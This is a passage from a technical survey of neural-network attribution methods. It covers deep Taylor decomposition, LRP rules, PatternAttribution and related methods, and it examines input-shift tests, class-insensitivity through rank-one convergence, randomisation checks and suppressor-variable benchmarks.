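Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested explanations with a change that makes no difference to the network's output. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. In general, if m is the shift and w the weights of a first-layer neuron, the new bias is

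b₂ = b₁ − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ,

which cancels the shift exactly. The two networks have the same weights, activations, gradients and outputs, and the same accuracy of 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues argue that their heatmaps should therefore be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The gradient alone met the requirement, but gradient × input did not. For deep Taylor decomposition, the outcome depended on the root. The two heatmaps differed when the root was zero, which makes the method the z-rule of LRP, but were the same with the roots of PatternAttribution, which come from the training data. Similarly, integrated gradients failed with zero as the reference and passed with a black image.

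Zero means black for one network and white for the other, so in the first network gradient × input can credit only the white strokes of a digit. In the second, a fully white stroke pixel has the value zero and gets no relevance, while the background can receive some. Each heatmap is correct relative to its own reference, but a user who thinks both show what the network looked at will misread at least one of them.

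Kindermans and colleagues did not test the first-layer rules that Montavon and colleagues had derived, but the rules' behavior can be worked out algebraically. The two networks are identical above the first layer, so only the first-layer rule can make their explanations differ. For example, the neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) outputs 4 at (3, 2). If both inputs fall by 1, the compensating bias is 1, and the new neuron, max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1), also outputs 4 at (2, 1).

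| Rule | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (6, −2) | (4, −1), and 1 for the bias |
| w²-rule | (3.2, 0.8) | (3.2, 0.8) |
| zᴮ-rule, with the range moving from 0–4 to −1–3 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| zᴮ-rule, with the range left at 0–4 | (3, 1) | (2.3, 1.7) |

The w²-rule passes because its fractions depend only on the weights. The zᴮ-rule passes if the user updates the range and the bias receives no relevance. The failure that Kindermans and colleagues report for deep Taylor decomposition therefore comes from the z-rule, which the original method does not apply to pixels.

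A constant shift can also vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to match. Now integrated gradients failed with the black reference as well, because a uniformly black picture no longer corresponds to what black had become. They went on to draw a cat and calculate a shift that would make the cat appear as the explanation of a chosen digit:

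m = ŝ / ∇f(x) − x,

where ŝ is the desired heatmap and the division is pixel by pixel. Adding this m to x makes gradient × input equal to ŝ. To keep the digit visible, they limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction. The cat still showed up in the heatmaps of gradient × input, of integrated gradients with either reference, and of deep Taylor decomposition with its root at zero. PatternAttribution's heatmap did not change.

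Someone who wanted to deceive in this way would need to control both the preprocessing and the first layer's biases. Adding m to the reference image as well restores the original integrated gradients heatmap, because the difference between input and reference is then unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data would have undone their shifts, but they do not consider this a systematic solution, since it may not undo other transformations. They also point out that anyone would notice a cat on top of a digit, while a similar manipulation of an audio or language model could go unnoticed.

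### Learning the root from data

PatternAttribution passes these tests because its roots move with the data. According to *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), the method searches for a root for each neuron in the direction of the neuron's learned pattern. The pattern is the direction in which the inputs vary when the signal varies. In the earlier example, the inputs were x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1), where y is the signal and ε is a distractor, and the weights (1, −1) recover y by cancelling ε.

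In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans and colleagues stress that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. If the distractor enters along (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), the weights must be (1, −2), even though the signal is still only in the first input. The w²-rule then assigns 80% of the output to the second input, which contains no signal. If there is only unstructured noise instead of a distractor, the smallest weight vector that recovers y points along the signal, and the w²-rule is right.

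For a linear neuron, Kindermans and colleagues estimate the pattern as

a = cov(x, y) / σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the neuron's output y. In the original example, x₁ is y + ε and x₂ is ε. If y and ε are uncorrelated, the covariances with y are σ² and 0, so a is (1, 0). The root is the input minus the estimated signal,

x̃ = x − a · Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,

and each input receives the fraction wᵢaᵢ of the neuron's relevance. At (3, 2), the formula gives the root (2, 2), as before. Adding a constant to the inputs changes their mean but not their covariance with y, so the fractions stay the same.

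ReLU neurons need a modified estimator. The weights have to cancel distractors only when the neuron is active, because otherwise the ReLU sets the output to zero anyway. A distractor may therefore look different on the two sides of the threshold. For the active side, Kindermans and colleagues use

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / Σᵢ wᵢ(E₊[xᵢy] − E₊[xᵢ]E[y]),

where y is the neuron's sum before the ReLU, E is the average over all training inputs, and E₊ is the average over those that activate the neuron. Taken literally, this formula is not invariant to a shift. Adding m to the inputs adds m · (E₊[y] − E[y]) to the numerator, and the two averages of y generally differ. The problem disappears if both averages of y run over the active cases, which is presumably what the software did, since the heatmaps in the shift test agreed.

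Learning the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each explanation takes one backward pass, similar to backpropagation but with wᵢaᵢ replacing each weight wᵢ. PatternAttribution passes the shift test but guarantees neither continuity nor conservation. The heatmap can jump at the same places as the gradient, because a neuron that has barely switched on passes down its full share of relevance. Relevance that reaches an inactive neuron goes no further, so in a deep network the relevances need not add up to the output.

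The evidence that the learned directions are better comes from two measurements on VGG-16. The first, already described, is how much information about a neuron's output remains after subtracting the estimated signal. By this measure, the weight vector did little better than a random direction above the first layer. The measure is not a fair test of the z-rule, which treats the entire input as signal and so leaves nothing to predict the output from.

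The other measurement, a selectivity test, tracked how the probability of the original class changed as parts of an image were removed. Kindermans and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 9 × 9-pixel patches and, in order of relevance, replaced up to 100 of them with their mean colour. PatternAttribution with the ReLU estimator lowered the probability fastest, by a large margin. The z-rule came next, slightly ahead of the w²-rule, and the linear estimator did worse than both, though better than a random order. But the linear estimator had beaten the weight vector on the first measure, so removing more information about each neuron's output evidently does not ensure a better heatmap for the whole network.

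Neither measurement used images whose true signal was known. Kindermans and colleagues had already called in 2016 for benchmarks with a known relevant component, and later researchers built some with deliberate distractor or suppressor variables. Choosing the root from data also doesn't fix other weaknesses of backward propagation. *When Explanations Lie* later found that PatternAttribution and deep Taylor decomposition both fail a test of whether heatmaps depend on the network's upper layers.

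## Heatmaps that ignore the network's upper layers, 2018 to 2026

### One heatmap for several classes

In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for each animal's class ("zebra" or "African elephant") should highlight only that animal. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that deep Taylor decomposition is class-insensitive, highlighting both animals for either class. They applied the zᴮ-rule to the first layer and the z⁺-rule to all the others in three ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph they made one heatmap for each of the three highest-scoring classes, and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical.

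Gu and colleagues attributed the problem to the forward pass, which determines which ReLU neurons are active and which neuron wins in each max-pool. Relevance reaches only those neurons, whichever class the user explains. But these restrictions determine only where relevance can go, not how much each neuron receives. Gradient × input is subject to the same restrictions, yet later measurements showed that its heatmaps change with the class.

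To make the heatmaps differ, Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, which subtracts one heatmap from another:

R = max(0, R_class − R_rest).

R_class is the ordinary heatmap for, say, "zebra". R_rest has two versions. One divides the zebra score evenly among all the other classes and propagates it back from there. The other starts from the zebra neuron, but with the signs of its weights reversed. The backward passes for R_class and R_rest start with the same total, and the rules conserve it, so subtracting one heatmap from the other needs no rescaling. With either version, the resulting zebra heatmap showed only the zebras, even in a picture where zebras mingled with elephants.

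The contrastive method's measured improvement over ordinary LRP was smaller than its heatmaps suggest. Gu and colleagues covered the most relevant point of each ImageNet validation image with a 9 × 9 patch and recorded how far the output for the correct class fell. On AlexNet, the drop was 0.162 with ordinary LRP and 0.209 with the first contrastive version. On VGG-16, the difference was only from 0.371 to 0.384, while Guided Backpropagation, an older method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, reached 0.448. Guided Backpropagation is class-insensitive, so this test evidently measures something other than the ability to tell classes apart.

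### Randomising the upper layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf examined the problem more widely in *When Explanations Lie*. They tested deep Taylor decomposition, several LRP rules, PatternAttribution, Guided Backpropagation and related methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer CIFAR-10 network. All results come from 200 validation images.

They first compared the heatmap for the correct class with the one for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. One group of methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one picture, VGG-16's z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by only 0.000371 in total absolute value after scaling to the range 0 to 1.

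The next test was a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down. The network's predictions become meaningless, so the heatmaps should change. The same group of methods failed. Their heatmaps' SSIM with the originals stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights. Randomising the last layer can turn a positive class score negative, which flips the sign of the whole z⁺ heatmap. The test therefore also compared the inverted heatmap and used the higher similarity.

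Sixt, Granz and Landgraf also devised a test that does not change the network. They replaced the relevances at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors, propagated both down, and measured the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the two results have the same pattern and differ only in brightness. They repeated this with five random vectors for each image. For every method except DeepLIFT and the z-rule, the median cosine rose to at least 0.99. On the six-layer network, the z⁺-rule raised it above 0.999999, so even a shallow network can lose nearly all information about where the relevance started.

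### Why the starting neuron stops mattering

For a fixed image, the z⁺-rule multiplies the relevances of each layer by a matrix. Column j contains the share of neuron j's relevance that each neuron in the layer below receives, so no entry is negative and each column adds up to one. The heatmap for class k is its score fₖ times column k of the product Z₁Z₂⋯Z_L of these matrices, where L is the number of layers. The matrices depend on the network and the image but not on the class. If all the columns of the product are the same, every class has the same heatmap apart from its brightness, and the product has rank one, meaning that its columns are all multiples of one vector.

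Multiplying such matrices makes their columns more alike. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After one layer, the first input's share is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the starting neuron. After two layers, the first column becomes 0.7 · (0.7, 0.3) + 0.3 · (0.4, 0.6) = (0.61, 0.39), and the second becomes 0.4 · (0.7, 0.3) + 0.6 · (0.4, 0.6) = (0.52, 0.48). Each new column is a weighted average of the old ones, so it must lie between them.

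| Layers | Shares from the first neuron | Shares from the second neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.57247, 0.42753) | (0.57004, 0.42996) | 0.0024 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so after five layers the first input gets about 57% of the relevance, whichever neuron it started from.

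*When Explanations Lie* proves more generally that if a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, the product of the matrices converges to a rank-one matrix. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone, and multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces columns inside that cone, so the cone narrows with each layer. In simulations, it narrowed exponentially fast.

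A real network has finitely many layers, each with a different matrix, so the theorem does not determine how far the convergence goes. That depends on how many inputs the neurons share. Two neurons with no inputs in common have orthogonal columns, so the layer does not bring their relevances closer together. In a dense layer, where neurons can share all their inputs, convergence is fast. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch, so relevance converges first within each part of the image and only later, as the patches overlap, across the whole image.

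PatternAttribution does not fit the theorem, because its matrices can have negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf could not prove that it always converges, but found that it did in VGG-16, more slowly than the z⁺-rule. Guided Backpropagation doesn't fit either, because it applies a ReLU during the backward pass, so it is not a product of fixed matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) supplements the rank-one result by deriving a similar insensitivity from milder assumptions that cover both Guided Backpropagation and LRP.

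### What negative terms change

The small network with two hidden layers from earlier shows how badly the z⁺-rule can misattribute a class score. At the input (3, 1), its upper neurons were g₁ = 6 and g₂ = 2. Suppose these are the scores of two classes. Near this point, g₁ equals 2x₁ and g₂ equals 2x₂, so each score depends on only one input variable.

| Class | Score near (3, 1) | Shares of x₁ and x₂, z⁺- and zᴮ-rule | Shares of x₁ and x₂, z-rule |
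|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 2x₁ | 67% and 33% | 100% and 0% |
| g₂ | 2x₂ | 75% and 25% | 0% and 100% |

Deep Taylor decomposition gives x₁ three quarters of the credit for a class that does not depend on it, a larger share than x₁ gets for the class that does. The z-rule gets both classes right because g₂ is h₁ − h₂, and the rule passes twice g₂'s relevance to h₁ and the negative of g₂'s relevance to h₂. The z⁺-rule drops the negative term and passes all of g₂'s relevance to h₁, which depends on both inputs.

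With two neurons in each layer, the difference between the columns of the product is the product of the differences in each layer. If all the entries lie between 0 and 1, no factor can be larger than 1. For the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules, the factors here are ⅓ and ¼, so the columns end up only 1/12 apart. For the z-rule, they are 4/3 and ¾, which multiply to 1. A deep network can have many factors above 1, which make small differences grow on the way down to the input. This helps explain why LRP-0 is so noisy in deep networks.

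Allowing negative entries does not always prevent convergence. If a matrix has columns (1.2, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), they differ by 0.6 in each entry, and using this matrix for five layers reduces the difference to about 0.08. In the cosine test, the common LRP setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged almost as much as the z⁺-rule. Even α = 5 and β = 4 converged considerably on ResNet-50, though less on VGG-16. Large enough values avoid convergence but produce noisy heatmaps.

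DeepLIFT avoids convergence in a different way. It explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference image, and passes positive and negative contributions down separately. At each linear layer, negative weights turn some of the positive relevance into negative relevance and vice versa, so the two streams keep mixing. *When Explanations Lie* tests whether this mixing prevents convergence by removing it. Each stream then becomes a separate chain of matrices. The matrices in the positive chain are non-negative. Those in the negative chain are non-positive, so the product of any two is non-negative. As the theory predicts, this altered DeepLIFT converged.

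Contrastive LRP instead leaves the matrices unchanged and displays the small difference between two nearly equal columns. In the five-layer example, that difference is 0.0024 of the output. This may be enough to distinguish a zebra from an elephant, but the method discards almost all of the relevance in the ordinary heatmap, and the remainder no longer adds up to the class score.

### Different rules in different layers

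Many users of LRP had already stopped applying one rule to every layer. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues describe the usual combination, which they call a composite, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). The composite applies LRP-0 or LRP-ε to the dense layers near the output and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers below. At the first layer, it may use the zᴮ-rule or a "flat" rule that divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues accept that the αβ-rule on its own tends to highlight the same features regardless of the class.

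The score was the share of positive relevance inside a box drawn around the object, multiplied by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area. This scaling was meant to give small objects more influence, and it means a uniform heatmap scores 1. One test used CaffeNet on the PASCAL VOC photographs, which often show several kinds of object. The other used VGG-16 on ImageNet, where each image has one labelled class.

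| Rules | PASCAL VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Composite with α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite with α = 2 and the flat rule | 2.72 | 1.90 |

With α = 1, the composite differs from the first row mainly in the dense layers. It scores far higher on PASCAL VOC but only slightly higher on ImageNet. Without the adjustment for size, the share of relevance inside the ImageNet boxes fell from 69.9% to 69.0%. One would expect this pattern if the composite mainly restores the ability to tell objects apart, although the two tests also used different networks.

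The measure assumes the networks rely on the object and not its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering one or the other with average colours. The class score consistently fell more when they covered the object. That supports the assumption on average, but a network may still use the background in some images, and the measure would then penalise a correct heatmap.

The composite at least partly answers the rank-one argument, because it replaces some of the non-negative matrices. VGG-16 has several dense layers, and LRP-0 lets their relevance depend on the class. But in the cosine test, convergence began as soon as the αβ-rule took over. The dense layers could still make the heatmap brighter in the dog's region or the cat's, but they could hardly change which details stood out within each region.

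ResNet-50 benefits less from the composite because it has only one dense layer, preceded by a layer that averages each feature over the whole image. The convolutional layers below work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, which a few 3 × 3 convolutions can mix. *When Explanations Lie* found that, on ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image. How much class information a composite restores therefore depends on the architecture, and a good result on VGG-16 may not hold for other networks.

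### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned whether randomising the upper layers is a good test, because it ranks methods in almost the opposite order from a deletion test. For the deletion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The output fell much faster when the patches were scored by Guided Backpropagation or several LRP variants than by the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients, but those last three methods did better under randomisation.

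One reason is that noisy heatmaps score well under SSIM. Its formula contains the covariance between the two heatmaps, which is zero for unrelated random patterns. A method that returned new random noise each time, regardless of the network, would therefore score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the gradient-based methods may do well for the same reason. Binder and colleagues show that two other common measures, rank correlation and squared distance, have the same weakness.

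Their other objection is that randomising the top layers of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make it affect the output, so a correct heatmap leaves it blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so it was correct that the heatmaps also changed little.

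Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Take two equally large groups of neurons, and let every activation in one group be at least ten times as large as any in the other. With random weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero, and provided that the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it with a probability of at most

½ − arctan(10)/π ≈ 3%.

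So even a random top layer will mostly draw on the same parts of the image as a trained one.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM after randomisation, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect. They do not dispute that a heatmap should depend on the network's parameters. Their objections apply to the randomisation test and do not refute the rank-one argument, which is algebraic, or the cosine test, which uses neither SSIM nor random weights. Noise and skip connections also do not explain why an elephant should count as evidence for "zebra". The paper's LRP examples mostly use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers, so they provide little evidence about the z⁺-rule applied throughout.

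The good deletion scores are also compatible with insensitivity to class. Most ImageNet photographs show one prominent object, so a heatmap that highlights whatever stands out will find it. Deleting the object lowers the score of the correct class, but the test doesn't check whether the heatmap would have been the same for any other class. *When Explanations Lie* gives this as one reason the fault went unnoticed for so long. The fault may not matter much for some uses. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features may be predictive on their own, and there is usually no second object to confuse them with.

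### Bounds on the relevances

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, return to the matrices themselves. Like Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, they write LRP as a product of matrices whose columns add up to one, and they ask how large the relevances can become. For the z⁺-rule, with an output relevance of 1, every value lies between 0 and 1. For β > 0, in a network of n layers, the gap between the highest and lowest possible values is at most

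2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹.

Neither bound depends on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient is the product of all the layers' weight norms. The bounds mainly serve to show how quickly the average heatmap converges over copies of an image with added noise or varied colours. The number of copies needed for a given precision grows with the square of the gap. This guarantee is useful for β = 0, but for β = 1 and 16 layers the bound is about 3.2 billion, so it hardly restricts anything.

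An experiment with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny compared two averages, each taken over 25, 50 or 100 heatmaps. The two averages differed hundreds to tens of thousands of times as much for the squared gradient as for the z⁺-rule, mostly because the two methods have different scales. After normalisation, they still differed two to five times as much for the squared gradient.

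Binder and colleagues presented this work at the CVPR conference in June 2026. They say that it explains why LRP reacts so little to randomised upper layers, but it explains only why the values stay in the same range. A bound on the values cannot explain why the pattern stays the same, because the heatmaps (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy the bound for the z⁺-rule yet highlight entirely different inputs. The rank-one result, which uses nearly the same matrices, does explain the pattern, but they don't discuss it in the paper.

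The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* shows why practitioners may be reluctant to give negative terms more weight. On all three networks, deletion scores got worse when β was too high or when γ, which sets the extra weight of positive contributions in LRP-γ, was too low. For Swin-V2-Tiny, the supplement presents γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. At γ = 1,000, LRP-γ is nearly the z⁺-rule, so choosing γ by deletion scores can lead back to a rule that loses the information about the class.

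## Low scores in comparison tables, 2019 to 2026

Two comparisons from 2021 place deep Taylor decomposition well below the best attribution methods. In the first, researchers measured how well heatmaps pick out the informative pixels of artificial images. In the second, researchers checked the formulas of fourteen methods against three principles, and deep Taylor decomposition satisfied only one. Class-insensitivity doesn't explain either result, because the first comparison used a single-layer network and the second was done one neuron at a time.

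### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable has no statistical relationship with the quantity a model predicts, but it improves the prediction by letting the model remove noise from other variables. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women. A physiological marker indicates it perfectly, but the marker's baseline level differs between the sexes. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may then wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

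In the earlier example with x = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1), the second input is a suppressor because it contains only the distractor, which the weights (1, −1) cancel.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it depends statistically on the target. With artificial data, this definition supplies a ground truth. They generated images of 8 × 8 pixels as

x = λ₁ · a · y + λ₂ · d · ρ + λ₃ · η,

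where y is the class (−1 or 1), ρ is the random strength of a distractor, and η is noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal pattern a has two blobs of opposite sign, in the upper left and lower left corners. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contains suppressors, and a perfect heatmap leaves the right half of the image blank. The factor λ₁ sets the strength of the signal and ranged from 0 to 0.08. At 0.08 the classifiers were almost always right.

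For each signal strength, they made 100 data sets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. For deep Taylor decomposition, LRP and PatternAttribution, they trained a one-layer network with two output neurons and computed the heatmaps with the package iNNvestigate.

### Two ways to score a heatmap

Wilming and colleagues took the absolute value of every relevance and compared the result with the known set of important pixels. Their first measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel has a higher absolute relevance than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

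The second measure is precision at 90% specificity. It uses the lowest threshold that excludes at least 90% of the unimportant pixels, and gives the share of important pixels among those that pass. Higher values are again better.

For example, suppose that four important pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Of ten unimportant pixels, one scores 0.8, one scores 0.5, and the other eight score 0.2. The four important pixels score higher than 10, 9, 8 and 0 of the unimportant ones. That is 27 of the 40 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 27/40, or about 0.68. For the second measure, only one unimportant pixel may score above the threshold, so the threshold is just above 0.5. Three pixels score above it, two of them important, so the precision is ⅔.

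If the weakest important pixel's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the AUROC increases to 35/40, or about 0.88, while the precision stays at ⅔. Wilming and colleagues included precision because a network may use only some of the informative pixels, and a heatmap should not lose many points for leaving out the rest.

### Moderate scores for deep Taylor decomposition

The paper shows the scores as box plots and describes most of them in words. With no signal, every method scored at chance. With the strongest signal, PatternAttribution, the related method PatternNet, and two statistical measures of how each pixel varies with the classifier's output scored close to perfect. Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP and SHAP (an approximation of the Shapley value) did moderately well. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time scored lower, with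 an AUROC of around 0.6.

These scores are for heatmaps averaged over all validation images. When Wilming and colleagues scored each image separately, the two pattern methods again did best, followed by the plain gradient. Deep Taylor decomposition's scores varied widely.

In the averaged heatmaps, deep Taylor decomposition gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, about as much importance as the upper left, where signal and distractor overlap. In a harder version of the task, Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left corner, so the classifier had to rely more on the suppressors. Most methods then gave the suppressors even more importance.

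PatternAttribution scored well, but its heatmaps for single images looked almost the same as its average heatmap and hardly resembled the images they were meant to explain. In this benchmark the important pixels are the same in every image, so a method could get a perfect score by returning one fixed heatmap. The benchmark does not test whether a method can locate objects whose position varies from image to image, as it does in real photographs.

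### How a suppressor gets half the credit

The two-input example reproduces the failure. Let two input vectors have the same signal, y = 1, with a distractor of 2 in the first and −2 in the second. The vectors are then (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the weights (1, −1) give an output of 1 for both. The z⁺-rule assumes non-negative inputs, so the table uses LRP's αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. This rule keeps only the positive products of input and weight, and matches the z⁺-rule when no input is negative.

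| Rule | Relevances at (3, 2) | Relevances at (−1, −2) | Average of the absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (3, −2) | (−1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| w²-rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| αβ-rule, α = 1 and β = 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first three rules all give the suppressor the same average importance as the input that contains the signal, though in different ways. The αβ-rule is the most misleading for a single image. It gives the correct answer at (3, 2) and the opposite answer at (−1, −2), although only the distractor has changed.

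Such reversals could explain why the scores of deep Taylor decomposition vary widely on single images. But the w²-rule would not produce them, because its fractions depend only on the weights, and the paper's description of the method does not specify which propagation rule was used, only that the software ran with its default settings.

Missing signs are at most a minor cause of the low score. The benchmark compares absolute values, so giving a negative contribution a positive sign does not lower a method's score. A rule that replaces negative contributions with zero still loses information, as it does for the first input at (−1, −2). Averaging over many images recovers much of that information, because the same pixel contributes positively in other images. The z-rule keeps all the signs and still ranks the two inputs equally.

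The network with weights (1, −1) uses its second input, the suppressor, since raising that input by 1 lowers the output by 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues hold that attribution should identify the features that influence the model. By that standard, the suppressor belongs in the heatmap, and the moderate scores do not show that deep Taylor decomposition misdescribes the network.

Wilming and colleagues accept that it can be useful to know that a model uses a feature, for instance when debugging, but they object to what readers infer from a heatmap. People usually assume that a highlighted brain region is connected with the disease, and a clinician who knows that it is not may reject a model that works well. This is a good argument against using such heatmaps to learn about a disease, but a much weaker one against using them to check a classifier, the purpose that Samek and colleagues emphasise.

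Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is also limited to a linear problem. They suggest combining the two kinds of importance by keeping only features that an attribution method highlights and that also depend statistically on the target. In the example, this would remove the second input from every heatmap in the table.

### A theorem about negative contributions

The other comparison is in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which expands the change in output between a reference and the input as a Taylor series and keeps the higher-order terms that simple Taylor decomposition drops. Some of these terms, such as x₁², involve one variable and clearly belong to it, but others involve several, and an attribution method needs a rule for dividing them among those variables.

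With a reference of zero, the term x₁³x₂ has a value of 2,000 at the input (10, 2). Integrated gradients divides this in proportion to the exponents, giving 1,500 to x₁ and 500 to x₂. The Shapley value gives 1,000 to each. Deng and colleagues consider both defensible. The proportional split suits investors whose returns should reflect their stakes, and the equal split suits neighbouring pixels, because a brighter pixel need not matter more. They object only when a method gives part of a term to a variable that does not appear in it.

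According to their theorem, deep Taylor decomposition does this. Consider one neuron, and call an input positive if its change from the reference raises the neuron's sum and negative if it lowers it. For a positive input i, the theorem states that

Rᵢ = Tᵢ + (zᵢ⁺ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′⁺) · T₋.

Here Tᵢ is the input's proper share, zᵢ⁺ is its weight times its change from the reference, and T₋ is the sum of all terms that involve a negative input. The attribution to each negative input is zero.

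The rule divides the neuron's whole change in output among the positive inputs, in proportion to zᵢ⁺. It properly divides the part that comes from terms involving only positive inputs. It also divides the remainder, T₋, among the positive inputs.

The neuron max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃) outputs 3 at (2, 2, 1). Relative to zero, its inputs contribute 4, 2 and −3, so T₋ is −3. The first input accounts for 4/6 of the positive total, so it is assigned 4/6 of the −3, which leaves it with 2. The second is assigned the remaining third, which leaves it with 1. The relevances are therefore (2, 1, 0), the same as the z⁺-rule gives directly. They still add to 3, but the first two inputs have each lost half their contribution and the third appears to have had no effect.

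Deng and colleagues conclude that deep Taylor decomposition and LRP's αβ-rule are both unsuitable for attribution. With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ-rule would return exactly (4, 2, −3) here, but only because the positive contributions happen to sum to twice the output. For other inputs, it would again give the wrong proportions.

### The choice of reference

The theorem is correct, but the size of the error depends on the reference point. Montavon and colleagues derived the z⁺-rule using a nonzero reference point. For this neuron, it is the root (1, 1, 1), which halves the first two inputs and leaves the third unchanged. The input differs from this root by (1, 1, 0). Multiplying these differences by the weights gives (2, 1, 0), which accounts for the neuron's whole output. No input is negative relative to this root, so T₋ is zero and the rule makes no error.

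The zᴮ-rule avoids the problem for a similar reason, since every input is positive or unchanged relative to the corner towards which the rule searches. Deng and colleagues rate DeepLIFT as correct on this point. DeepLIFT gives the same relevances as the zᴮ-rule for the earlier neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) if its reference is that corner.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out defending each neuron's decomposition separately. But deep Taylor decomposition uses a new root for every neuron, while DeepLIFT compares the image with one reference image throughout the network. The z⁺-rule therefore doesn't show how the image differs from a black one, and moving the −3 onto the other inputs is an error when that is the question.

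### One principle out of three

From this framework, Deng and colleagues derive three principles for a good attribution method:

- **Low approximation error:** the terms that the method takes into account should make up nearly the whole change in output.
- **Correct assignment:** each term should go only to the variables that appear in it, and should go to them in full.
- **Unbiased reference:** the differences between input and reference should be of similar size for all features. A black reference violates this, because white pixels differ from it much more than dark ones.

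Grad-CAM produces coarse heatmaps from a late convolutional layer, and Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs.

| Method | Low approximation error | Correct assignment | Unbiased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP-ε | no | no | no |
| Deep Taylor, LRP-αβ | yes | no | no |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley value, Grad-CAM, Expected Gradients | yes | yes | yes |

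The table's verdicts are derived from formulas, so a score of one out of three does not measure how well deep Taylor decomposition explains any network. Some of the verdicts also depend on the kind of network. Deng and colleagues assume smooth activation functions because a deep ReLU network is not differentiable, so the Taylor expansion does not apply to it. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that gradient × input adds up exactly to the output in a ReLU network without biases, so there it would seem to qualify for a "yes" in the first column.

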